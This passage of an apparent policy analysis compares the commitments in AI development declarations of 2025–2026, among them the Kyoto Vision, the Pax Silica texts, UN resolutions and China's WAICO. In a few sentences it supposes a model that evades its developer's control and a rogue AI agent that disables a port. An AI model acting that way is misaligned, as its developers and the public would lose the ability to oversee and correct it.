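The four promises on access specify who will act and what they will do, but they include no deadline, measure or way to check compliance. *Don't be dazzled by fools' gold* (Curry, 2026) found no specific commitments anywhere in the Vision. "Expand" is still a better verb than the G20's "aim to invest" because it implies a direction. A government would have broken the promise if its country's researchers had less compute in 2028 than in 2026, but this could only be shown if someone had measured compute in both years.

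Cyprus and Kazakhstan have far less compute than the United States or Japan. If each government expands access only for scientists in its own country, that gap could remain as wide as before. A Cypriot laboratory may also depend on American models, and the US government showed in June that it can suspend foreigners' access to them. A promise to share some compute across borders would have helped the smaller endorsers more than anything in the published accounts of the text.

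The Vision's most ambitious idea is experiments that machines run by themselves. EcoPortal describes this as autonomous discovery in a "closed loop". An AI system proposes a hypothesis and designs an experiment, robots carry it out, and the system uses the result to choose the next experiment. According to Constantin, the Vision includes robotic laboratories that would run hundreds of experiments at once. The White House said the declaration recognises this as an opportunity, which is a belief about the technology, and no government promised to build such a laboratory.

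### Risk

The clause on integrity addresses one danger of automated science, that it can produce mistakes very quickly. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California reported that a robotic laboratory had made about 40 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that none was new. Standards of reproducibility and transparency help scientists catch errors like this.

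Such standards do little against misuse. IANS and EcoPortal both describe the Vision in some detail, and neither mentions a clause on biological weapons, security or loss of control. The promises on AI tools and experimental facilities raise the issue of misuse directly. Someone who gets dangerous instructions from a chatbot still needs considerable practical skill to make a pathogen, and an automated laboratory could supply some of that skill. Existing laws on laboratory safety still apply and the ministers had only a page, which could justify omitting such a clause, but governments that expand access to both AI tools and experimental facilities should also ask laboratories to screen what their users order.

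Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, did raise the danger in Kyoto. Speaking beside Kratsios, he said that superintelligence in the wrong hands could be "super dangerous" and that countries had to build trust to control it. Constantin notes that SoftBank has put $64.6 billion into OpenAI and that Bloomberg found the warning uncharacteristic of Son. The remark deserves some weight because an investor with that much at stake has a reason to play down the risks, though describing a product as immensely powerful is also a form of praise.

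### The American report behind the Vision

The Vision draws on Kratsios's *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026), a report to Trump published on 21 July. The title echoes *Science: The Endless Frontier*, the 1945 report in which the engineer Vannevar Bush argued for government funding of basic research, much of it at universities. The White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026) calls the new report the first comprehensive rethinking of American science since Bush's. In it Kratsios argues that the country adapted after the Second World War by "reinventing our scientific institutions" and "must do so again today".

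Eos, a magazine about Earth and space science, describes three main directions in the report: more money for AI, closer ties with private industry, and an overhaul of the federal funding process. Rønning adds that in the 123-page report Kratsios favours sending a smaller share of research money through universities, relying less on peer review (other scientists judging proposals), and giving politicians more say over what scientists study.

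Unlike the Vision, Kratsios's report came with requirements for American officials. He and the White House budget director, Russ Vought, issued a memorandum with it that requires research agencies to submit an action plan within 90 days and to follow the guidance in their 2028 budget requests, according to the University of Washington's *OSTP Releases "Science: A New Golden Age" Report* (2026). The budget office can therefore check whether the agencies complied. Kratsios led both efforts within three months, which suggests that the Kyoto text was vague by choice, since more governments will endorse a text that makes no specific demands.

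A government that endorsed the Vision did not thereby endorse the report, and it took on no legal duty under either. It could hardly have agreed with the whole report. The American Educational Research Association's *OSTP Releases "Science: A New Golden Age" Report and Recommendations* (2026) lists "Secure U.S. Dominance" in critical and emerging technologies as one of the report's four themes, a goal that neither Germany nor Japan has any reason to share.

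The political connection is closer. Curry thinks the Vision "leans heavily" on the report, and Rønning finds the same vocabulary in both. Kratsios connected them at the launch, saying that the United States was leading the reform of research under Trump and that the Vision showed "the world is ready to move forward with us". Four days later the White House held a summit named after the report, where it announced new science programmes (White House's *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026)).

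### The objections

Curry writes for the Research on Research Institute, which studies how science works, so he belongs to the field of metascience that the ministers welcomed. He considers the Vision "sensible, if rather innocuous" and directs most of his criticism at the report. He finds the report nostalgic, nationalistic and too confident about AI. He also notes that it does not recognise how much science gains from international collaboration, although it is the basis for a declaration by 17 countries.

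Curry also objects to the report's claim that scientific institutions have used their autonomy "as a shield against accountability". He sees some truth in this, but thinks an administration that has cut funding for research on climate, gender, misinformation and vaccine hesitancy is poorly placed to say it. More broadly, he complains that the Vision and the report offer "one particular viewpoint" on how science should advance, when science depends on constant argument. This criticism seems fair to the report but less fair to the Vision, in which ministers encouraged governments to try several kinds of funding and institutions and to study the results.

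German research organisations raised concerns about the Vision, which their government had endorsed. The German Rectors' Conference, which represents universities, questioned the phrase "new institutional models" and said that research funding should be "guided first and foremost by scientific not political principles". Rønning reports that the German Research Foundation, the country's main public funder of university research, said it would watch whether the United States used the Vision to change funding in ways that weaken the independence of universities and other research institutions.

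Curry shares some of the rectors' concerns but called their statement "tin-eared". Voters pay for much of this research, so politicians have a legitimate role in setting its broad direction, though it is hard to say where that role should end. The immediate danger looks small in Germany, where the constitution protects the freedom of research and "new institutional models" could simply describe an agency like SPRIND. The phrase is more worrying in the United States, where the administration has also proposed rules that would give political appointees, rather than expert reviewers, the final say on research grants. Moran's *Europe voices concerns on changes to US federal grant rules* reports many thousands of objections to them.

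The Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters took the firmest position. Its leadership had already warned against the American report in August. In October its president, Annelin Eriksen, told Forskerforum that Norway should openly reject the Kyoto Vision, and that it was strange the government had not done so immediately. She argued that signing would support an American policy that restricts universities and treats science as a tool. Stand Up for Science, an American campaign group, also feared that the White House would use foreign endorsements in arguments at home.

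Kratsios's remarks at the launch show that this fear was reasonable, but it is less clear how much the endorsements help him. Congress sets the science agencies' budgets, and the administration can already direct much of their work without foreign ministers' approval. Eriksen's case is strongest as an argument for solidarity with American scientists, since it is hard to show that one more signature would change what happens to them.

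### The replies

When Kratsios launched the Vision, before most of these objections appeared, his main argument for it was that super intelligence applied to science would be "the greatest force in history for democratising research". The claim has some merit, because a small laboratory that cannot afford a statistician or a programmer can now get much of that help from a model. But the laboratory needs a good model and enough compute, and the ministers left both dependent on each government's budget and the companies that own the models.

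Some American scientists' groups were also more interested in carrying out the July report than in opposing it. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in *What Does it Take to Deliver a New Golden Age?* (2026) that the public would judge the next era of American science by new cures, products and opportunities in their own communities. That standard doesn't answer the critics' question of who should choose the projects.

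Curry and Rønning both describe the dispute in Germany, but neither reports a response from the German government. Norway's ministry did not respond when Forskerforum asked what it thought of the Vision's content. A government that had to defend its endorsement could call the text innocuous, as Curry does, but it would then have to explain why the text was worth endorsing.

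## What do technology deals and supply-chain declarations commit states to build?

At Kyoto, ministers promised scientists more compute without explaining who would supply the chips or the electricity. The United States has taken up those questions with smaller groups of governments through its Technology Prosperity Deals, a partnership with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and the supply-chain initiative Pax Silica. The governments themselves promised to build very little, although the agreements cover data centres, minerals, energy and ports and so sound more concrete than the G20's aims. Companies made many of the definite spending plans, and the largest government sums are in separate trade and investment deals.

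### The Technology Prosperity Deals

On 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit, the United States and Britain signed the first of these deals, a non-binding memorandum of understanding on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. On AI, the two governments intended to run joint research programmes, give scientists access to compute, develop rules that favour innovation, and promote exports of American and British AI.

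The memorandum also contains a short safety pledge. The governments wanted Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to work together to measure advanced models, understand what they can do, and exchange staff. They did not specify which models the two bodies would test or what should happen after a bad result. The clause was still useful because both bodies already employed people who could carry it out.

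The deal was to take effect alongside progress on a wider trade agreement, which made it easy for the United States to suspend. It did so in December 2025, days after Britain had signed Pax Silica's founding declaration. American officials were reportedly frustrated with British food standards and with Britain's tax on large digital companies. The dispute therefore suspended the safety clause too, at least on paper. Britain has since joined further American initiatives, including the San Francisco Declaration, but that does not show that the suspension has ended.

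Japan signed a deal on 28 October 2025, and South Korea signed one the next day. Both deals again combined AI exports and innovation-friendly rules with cooperation between the American centre and the countries' own AI safety institutes. The December suspension applied only to Britain. That same month, in the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2025), the United States and Japan said their recent memoranda, including the one on science and technology, had sped up their cooperation.

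The United States signed another Technology Prosperity Deal, with Sweden, at a NATO meeting in Helsingborg in 2026. Sweden's foreign minister expected it to "unlock new potential for our shared security and prosperity", according to *Pax Silica*, an article on an activist website.

### The partnership with the UAE

The United States and the UAE announced an AI partnership in May 2025, when Trump visited Abu Dhabi. Its main project is a data-centre campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The Emirati company G42 is building the campus, and American companies are to run much of the computing there.

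In return, the UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Few development pledges include a measure this clear. An outsider could check it by comparing the capacity of the two sets of data centres, although the governments set no deadline for matching them.

The UAE also promised to align its national security rules with American ones and to keep US technology from anyone the US government had not approved. American officials worried mainly about China. The clause covers who gets the chips, and the governments announced nothing comparable about how models trained on them should behave. G42 had made promises of that kind separately, when it signed the company commitments at Seoul.

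Even with the partnership, G42 needed an American licence to obtain chips. The US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most powerful chips to the company only in November 2025. In February 2026 G42 announced a framework for assuring others that it meets Pax Silica's requirements, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The partnership was still active in June 2026. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, who said recent events had made the joint group's work "even more meaningful".

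### Whose money it was

Governments announced very large sums around these deals, but most of the money was not for AI and some was unrelated to the deals.

| Partner | Sum | Who would pay | Where they would spend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £31 billion | American technology companies | Britain |
| Japan | $550 billion | Japanese state-backed lenders, mainly through loans and guarantees | United States |
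| South Korea | $350 billion | The government, state-backed lenders and companies | United States |
| UAE | $1.4 trillion over ten years | State funds and companies | United States |

The British figure is the smallest and the most relevant. Microsoft accounted for £22 billion of it, over four years, and Google for £5 billion. The memorandum did not oblige either company to spend anything, and some of the investment would have happened anyway. Google had been building a data centre at Waltham Cross, north of London, since early 2024 and opened it in the week of Trump's visit.

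Japan and South Korea made their promises in trade deals that lowered American tariffs, and can meet them by paying for shipyards, power stations or medicines as well as chip factories. The UAE announced its investment plan two months before the AI partnership. Adding these sums together gives a large total, but not a meaningful measure of AI investment.

### Pax Silica's founding declaration

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington research institute ITIF: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reports that the State Department presented the initiative as the first time countries had organised around computing power, silicon, minerals and energy as "shared strategic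 assets".

The declaration, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published with the joint statement, is about a page and a half long and mostly states what the signatories recognise, believe and understand. They "encourage efforts to partner" on nearly everything AI needs, from mineral refining and energy to chips and "frontier foundation models". They also intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against what they call non-market practices. Their examples of market distortion are overcapacity and dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices).

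The closest the signatories come to a construction plan is saying that they "seek to build and deploy trusted information networks", including fibre-optic cables and data centres. They give no locations, capacity, budget or date. Because they say only that they "seek to" build, a government could build nothing and still be consistent with the declaration.

The signatories' most valuable promise, especially for smaller countries, is that they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. In June 2026, the month of the second Pax Silica summit, the US government temporarily suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The word "endeavor" permits such suspensions, so the declaration does not guarantee supply to countries that rely on American models.

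### How the membership grew

Qatar and the UAE joined Pax Silica, a group that admits only partners Washington trusts, in January 2026. India joined on 20 February, alongside the AI summit in New Delhi, and signed a bilateral statement on AI with the United States at the same event, according to PIO TV's *India-US Ai Opportunity Partnership After India Joins Pax Silica Initiative*. That same week, India also hosted a declaration that, unlike Pax Silica, was open to everyone.

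Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported that another nine parties signed at the June summit. The European Commission signed for the EU that day, according to its notice, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

ITIF counted 25 signatories by August. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The two totals agree if ITIF left out Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state. Accounts of the founding group differ more. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) gives eleven signatories, while the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists nine countries, including the Netherlands and the UAE. Some counts probably include governments that attended the launch or joined soon afterwards.

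At the June summit, 35 governments also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The one-page statement covers most of the ways of advancing AI. The signatories support "pro-innovation" regulation, plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and intend to "expand access to AI compute". They will also "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack".

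The signatories expressed a "desire to pursue" this approach and then used verbs such as "aim", "plan", "endeavor" and "explore", although Middle East AI News wrote that the statement "commits" governments to such things. The clause on regulation is broader than the G20's, because the signatories did not mention gaps that new rules might need to fill.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the seven founders of Pax Silica, along with India, Qatar and the UAE, signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at a meeting Helberg had convened. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) summarises the State Department's release, in which the department said the group now had "a common baseline and a path to act on it".

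The baseline is a shared definition of what needs protection, which the founding declaration lacked. The signatories defined two categories.

- Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials, knowledge, components and manufacturing capabilities that AI supply chains need. They qualify if a hostile actor that stole or acquired them could gain a significant military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, or could endanger national or economic security.
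- Critical infrastructure includes ports, transport, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms used to manage them. It qualifies if disruption, hostile control or a leak of its data could seriously harm the economy or essential services.

These definitions are very broad. They clearly cover chip designs, and might also cover a chemical that chipmakers use or the software that schedules cranes in a harbour. They are broad because a shortage of one obscure component can stop a whole factory. But a government could also use them to protect almost any domestic industry from foreign buyers.

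The ten governments proposed five working groups, on innovation-friendly policy, the use of AI in important industries, supply-chain cooperation, secure hubs for industry and shipping, and security and resilience. These groups are the declaration's most practical result, and outsiders will be able to see whether they meet, but the signatories apparently set no targets for them. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the signatories also did not specify how they would implement their commitments or how Congress and the public could judge the results.

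Helberg pointed out that the technology for designing chips, the equipment for making them and the ports that ship them may all be in different countries, according to 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. This is the best argument for a coalition, but the first ten signatories did not include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, or the Netherlands, home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on them. 金融界 reported that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign within the week.

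Tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against Pax Silica over a proposed hub site about the size of 3,000 football fields, Maxwell (2026) reported in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* the day after the signing. The host government eventually has to consider who lives on a site, even if diplomats agreed to the hub in general terms without asking.

### What Washington has offered to fund

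The State Department has announced two sums of its own for Pax Silica. One is $250 million in foreign aid, which it said in March 2026 it intended to allocate to a fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. It hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add to the fund. Bureaucracy Times found no record of how much, if any, Congress had approved or the department had spent. The full $250 million would be less than 1% of what Microsoft alone promised to spend in Britain.

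The other sum is up to $50 million for a "Silicon Highway", a system for checking cargo that would start in Panama. It would verify shipments cryptographically, use AI to estimate which ones are risky, and let trusted cargo through faster. The department announced a competition for the money on 12 August and closed applications eight days later. The public listing gave the programme's total funding as $0, which may be a clerical matter. By mid-November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the money.

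This is one of the few things in Pax Silica that someone is meant to build, and it raises familiar questions about AI systems. A wrong risk score could delay a company's goods, and a company without trusted status could lose business to rivals. Bureaucracy Times asks how such companies would get errors corrected and who would see the data. The department's guidance to applicants covers technical standards and conflicts of interest but leaves some safeguards undecided.

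### Security against rivals and safety from AI

The founding declaration uses the word "security" nine times, eight of them to refer to the security of economies, investments, supply chains or nations. In the ninth, the signatories recognise that "trustworthy systems" are essential to their "mutual security and prosperity", without explaining what makes a system trustworthy. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the declaration or in the statement that 35 governments signed in June.

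The signatories are protecting themselves from other states and from supply interruptions. Helberg said "dependency is vulnerability" in a speech reported in New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*. He saw the central question as who would control the industrial foundations of AI and who would have to depend on them.

AI safety concerns the harm that AI systems can do, including systems built by friendly companies in friendly countries. Suppose a company trains a model in Texas on Taiwanese chips, with a reliable power supply and no foreign spies. Its supply chain is secure, but the model might still evade its developer's control or help a terrorist make a pathogen. Conversely, a blockade that cut off chips from Taiwan would be a disaster for supply-chain security, even if no AI system had caused any harm.

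The two aims overlap. A thief who copies a powerful model's weights also gets around any limits its developer has placed on access. The companies at Seoul promised to invest in protecting their unreleased weights, and the San Francisco definition of sensitive technologies is broad enough to include weights. Keeping advanced chips from a hostile government may also prevent that government from misusing AI. The definition of critical infrastructure would apply to a port that a rogue AI agent had disabled, because the definition concerns the damage and not only the attacker. The signatories would have a reason to defend the port, but they have not promised to test the agent before its release.

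The working group on security and resilience could take up such tests if its members wanted to. Britain could contribute experience, since its AI Security Institute counts severe dangers from the models themselves as security matters. So far, the State Department's account of the group's parent text suggests a focus on chips, cables and ports. The Technology Prosperity Deals contain more about AI safety than the Pax Silica texts do, in brief clauses on cooperation between institutes.

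### Prosperity for whom?

The founders of Pax Silica promised "lasting prosperity of our peoples", meaning the peoples of the countries that sign. Their declaration never names China, but Jewish Insider and the Atlantic Council both describe reducing dependence on it as a main purpose of the initiative. The group also leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean reports criticism that this is inconsistent and that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but still considers it the best placed grouping of its kind.

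The San Francisco Declaration did not itself restrict trade, at least not immediately, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out. A new American rule restricted it four days after the signing. The United States already required licences to send the most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips over the internet from data centres elsewhere, such as in Southeast Asia. Since 19 November 2026, advanced chips have needed an American licence if they are used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

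Unlike any of the declarations, this rule is law. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule can also cost America's partners money, because a data-centre owner in a Pax Silica country may have to turn away Chinese customers or ask Washington for permission to serve them.

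China objected to the San Francisco Declaration before the rule took effect. On 16 November, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said AI was the common wealth of humanity and countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed and exclusive small circles, 金融界 reported. The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily accused the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026). China promotes its own World AI Cooperation Organisation as an alternative.

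The State Department had addressed this kind of complaint in advance. When Pax Silica launched in December 2025, the department called it a "positive-sum partnership" that was "not about isolating others", according to Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. It presented the initiative as coordination among countries that want to stay competitive and prosperous.

This answer is reasonable for minerals. China's 2025 restrictions on rare-earth exports showed how much damage a dominant supplier can do, and new mines and refineries elsewhere would make supplies more reliable even for countries outside the group. The restrictions also weaken China's complaint about blockades. The answer is much less convincing for advanced chips, because the remote-access rule is meant to deny Chinese companies computing power that others can still use.

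Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers call Pax Silica a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The group's texts do not yet give it that power. Each government still decides its own export controls, and the United States, which controls much of the essential technology, can act without asking the others. It may soon tighten its controls further. In early December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

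## How do China, developing countries and the UN frame AI development?

The World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China promotes as an alternative to Pax Silica, belongs to a second group of development pledges. In this group, governments mostly promise access and capacity-building, while Washington's partners promise light regulation and secure supply chains. Access means that countries can use models, data and compute at an affordable price. Capacity-building is the UN's term for training people and creating the institutions a country needs to benefit much from access. The main supporters are China and the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, which diplomats often call the Global South.

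### The two UN resolutions of 2024

The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, passed two non-binding resolutions on civilian AI in 2024. The United States led the first, on 21 March, and China led the second, on 1 July. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote.

| | March resolution | July resolution |
|---|---|---|
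| Led by | United States | China |
| Co-sponsors | More than 120, including China | More than 140, including the United States |
| Main subject | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development | International cooperation on capacity-building |
| Help for developing countries | Calls on states to help them gain access to AI and digital infrastructure | Encourages training, technical assistance, joint laboratories and agreed transfers of technology |
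| Safeguards | Encourages testing before deployment, incident reporting and labels on AI content | Repeats "safe, secure and trustworthy" but gives little detail |
| Markets | Encourages national rules that support innovation and investment | Calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" |

The American text also begins with access, and in its first operative clause members resolve to close the AI gap between and within countries. It then covers three of the four measures usually found in safety pledges, omitting risk thresholds, but only encourages states to act on those three. Its firmest clause calls on states to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law", but each government decides which systems those are. The text does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, though 28 countries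 had signed the Bletchley Declaration less than five months earlier.

China most likely aimed its clause on the business environment at American restrictions on chip exports. The United States could still co-sponsor the text, because it does not define discrimination and a government that restricts chips for security reasons will deny that it discriminates. The clause on technology transfer is also harmless to companies, because it applies only on terms that both sides accept. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary. He was right on paper, because a government could carry out both without contradiction.

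### The Global Digital Compact, the panel and the dialogue

In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on the internet, data and AI, as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. They promised to start a global dialogue on AI governance and create an independent scientific panel to assess AI's risks and opportunities. They also promised partnerships to give developing countries more access to training, compute and open models, and asked the UN secretary-general to suggest voluntary ways to fund this.

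Much of the case for the new bodies came from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an expert group that advised the UN. The experts looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 principles, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement. Every G7 country had taken part in all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had taken part in none.

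The General Assembly took almost a year to agree on the terms for the two bodies, in resolution 79/325 of August 2025. According to Xinhua, the panel has 40 experts, who were to present annual reports at dialogues in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, told the Assembly that the benefits of AI depended on fair access and that governance had to respect sovereignty. Denmark, speaking for the EU, expected the new bodies to help developing countries in particular.

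The United States had not blocked the resolution, but in February 2026 it voted against appointing the panel's members and said the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. Paraguay was the only other country to vote against, and 117 countries voted in favour.

Governments have kept the Compact's promises about institutions better than most of the other promises in these texts, probably because they were specific and easy to fulfil. But neither the panel nor the dialogue can commit a government to anything. The panel's reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and the dialogue's co-chairs summarise the discussion instead of negotiating a text. The panel's evidence could still matter a good deal to a country with no AI safety institute.

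The promise of money has fared worse. At the New Delhi summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for $3 billion for a fund to build basic AI capacity in developing countries. That is less than 0.5% of what Kratsios said the four largest American AI companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026.

### China's action plan

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. Three days earlier, the White House had published its own action plan, which aimed to win the AI race. China's thirteen-point plan presents AI as a public good that countries should develop together. It is a proposal to other governments, so its publication did not commit them to anything.

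Most of the plan's points concern development. China wants countries to build data centres, clean power and networks, support open-source communities, share good data, agree on technical standards, and use AI in public services. It also wants richer countries to help poorer ones with infrastructure and training. China supports the UN as the main forum and asks governments to carry out the Global Digital Compact.

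One point of the plan covers safety, in more detail than anything the G20 ministers agreed at Chapel Hill. It proposes a system for testing and evaluating risks, stricter management of more dangerous uses, sharing information about threats, and joint responses to emergencies. The plan does not set a threshold at which a developer should stop, and it leaves the testing to future cooperation.

On the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation for AI.

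### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Before then, no country had formally announced that it would join, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), a Reuters report. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Digital Policy Alert's *Agreement on Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) also names South Africa.

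More countries joined within weeks. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed at a meeting on 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) adds Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica, for a total of 37 countries. In November, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) put the number of founding members at 38.

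#### Purposes and organs

WAICO's stated purposes are to promote cooperation and global governance, and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction", according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a body of post-Soviet communications authorities, gives a more practical description. It includes wider access to AI technologies and services among the objectives and lists three main functions: harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together, and supporting open-source AI.

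According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a Council makes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and admit any non-member state as an observer, so the United States could attend without joining. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, compares WAICO to the Global Partnership on AI, which a group of mostly rich democracies launched in 2020 and later merged into the OECD's work. The title of Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) is therefore slightly overstated, though WAICO appears to be the first such body with its own founding treaty and a membership open to every state.

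#### How a founding agreement differs from a declaration

A founding agreement such as WAICO's is a treaty that creates an organisation, which can then hire staff, hold a budget and take decisions that nobody foresaw at the signing, whereas a political declaration is complete once governments endorse it. Members usually have to follow the organisation's rules on contributions and voting, and they must give formal notice to leave. The Council of Europe's convention is also a treaty, but its purpose is to regulate what its parties do with AI. A state could be legally bound by WAICO's agreement and still have no duty to change anything about AI at home.

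Neither China Daily nor RCC mentions a duty to test models, publish results, report incidents or respect a risk threshold. Both describe safety as one of the organisation's aims, which leaves the Council to decide what, if anything, members should do about it.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The ratification decision sets no date for the agreement to take effect. China was the first member to approve it, EconoTimes reported, and the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Вести.ru reported that Russia's foreign ministry would notify the Chinese government, which suggests that China keeps the official record of who has joined.

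Founding treaties generally come into force once a set number of states have ratified them. China has secured enough ratifications quickly before. Thirty-three countries signed the convention for its International Organization for Mediation in May 2025, and the organisation opened in Hong Kong that October.

WAICO's launch came with a promise of 5,000 places on specialised AI training courses for people from developing countries, according to Tsinghua University's CISS, a research centre in Beijing. That is a small number for countries with billions of inhabitants, but the Carolina Principles and the Kyoto Vision contain no numerical commitments.

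### BRICS and APEC

BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, issued a leaders' statement on AI governance at its July 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro. The group has eleven members, including China, India, Brazil, Russia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, according to *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a brief from South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries. The leaders wanted the UN to be at the centre of AI governance and defended each country's right to make its own rules. They asked for fair access to the technology, support for open-source AI, and payment for people whose work trains the models. They gave more space to jobs, bias and misinformation than to severe accidents.

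The members have not acted as a bloc since then. India and the UAE joined the American-led Pax Silica within eight months, while China, Russia, Brazil and others founded WAICO.

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) includes both the United States and China. Its leaders met in Gyeongju, South Korea, in autumn 2025 and endorsed a voluntary AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030. The initiative covers innovation, skills and infrastructure investment, the parts of AI policy on which the two countries disagree least. Xi used the meeting to promote WAICO, the organisation planned for Shanghai. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) counts this among the preparations for WAICO. China chaired APEC in 2026, the initiative's first year.

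### Lack of access as a harm

Supporters of these texts argue that people can be harmed by not having AI. For example, a district hospital may have a scanner but no radiologist, and a model that could read the scans may be too expensive or not work in the local language. A patient who dies of a missed tumour is as badly off as one who dies because an AI system made a mistake. Safety pledges typically cover deaths caused by AI mistakes but not deaths caused by a lack of access to AI.

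If AI makes firms in rich countries much more productive, their competitors in poor countries may also lose customers and end up worse off than if AI did not exist. People without access to AI tend to lack influence too. According to Xinhua, Guterres made this point at the Shanghai conference when he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

The argument is good, and strongest for uses that already work and meet an urgent need. But promises about models may not address what most of these people lack. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that about 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, and researchers at Oxford found that year that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. A clinic with unreliable electricity gains little from an open model. The texts also set no numerical targets apart from the 5,000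 training places, so nobody will be able to say in 2030 whether the gap has closed as promised.

Showing that a harm exists does not establish who should pay to remove it. Few people think a company must give its product to everyone who would benefit. It is easier to argue that a government has an obligation when it blocks sales between willing sellers and buyers, as American export controls do. The US government replies that the same chips can train military systems. This is true, but it is a much weaker reason to block sales to a hospital in a country that threatens no one.

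#### Open models

Access and safety conflict most clearly over open models. If a developer publishes a model's weights, a university in Ethiopia or Laos can run and adapt it without asking permission, and no foreign government can switch it off. This is probably the cheapest way to spread advanced AI, which is why China, whose companies publish the best open-weight models, emphasizes it so much.

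Nobody can recall a published model if it turns out to help people make pathogens, and a skilled user can train away its safeguards. This hardly matters for an ordinary translation model, but for a frontier model, the evaluation before release may be the last chance to prevent misuse. A serious pledge to share open models would therefore need to include a pledge to test them first. RCC's summary of WAICO lists open-source support as a function and safe AI as an objective, but does not connect them.

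### Does this extend Chinese influence?

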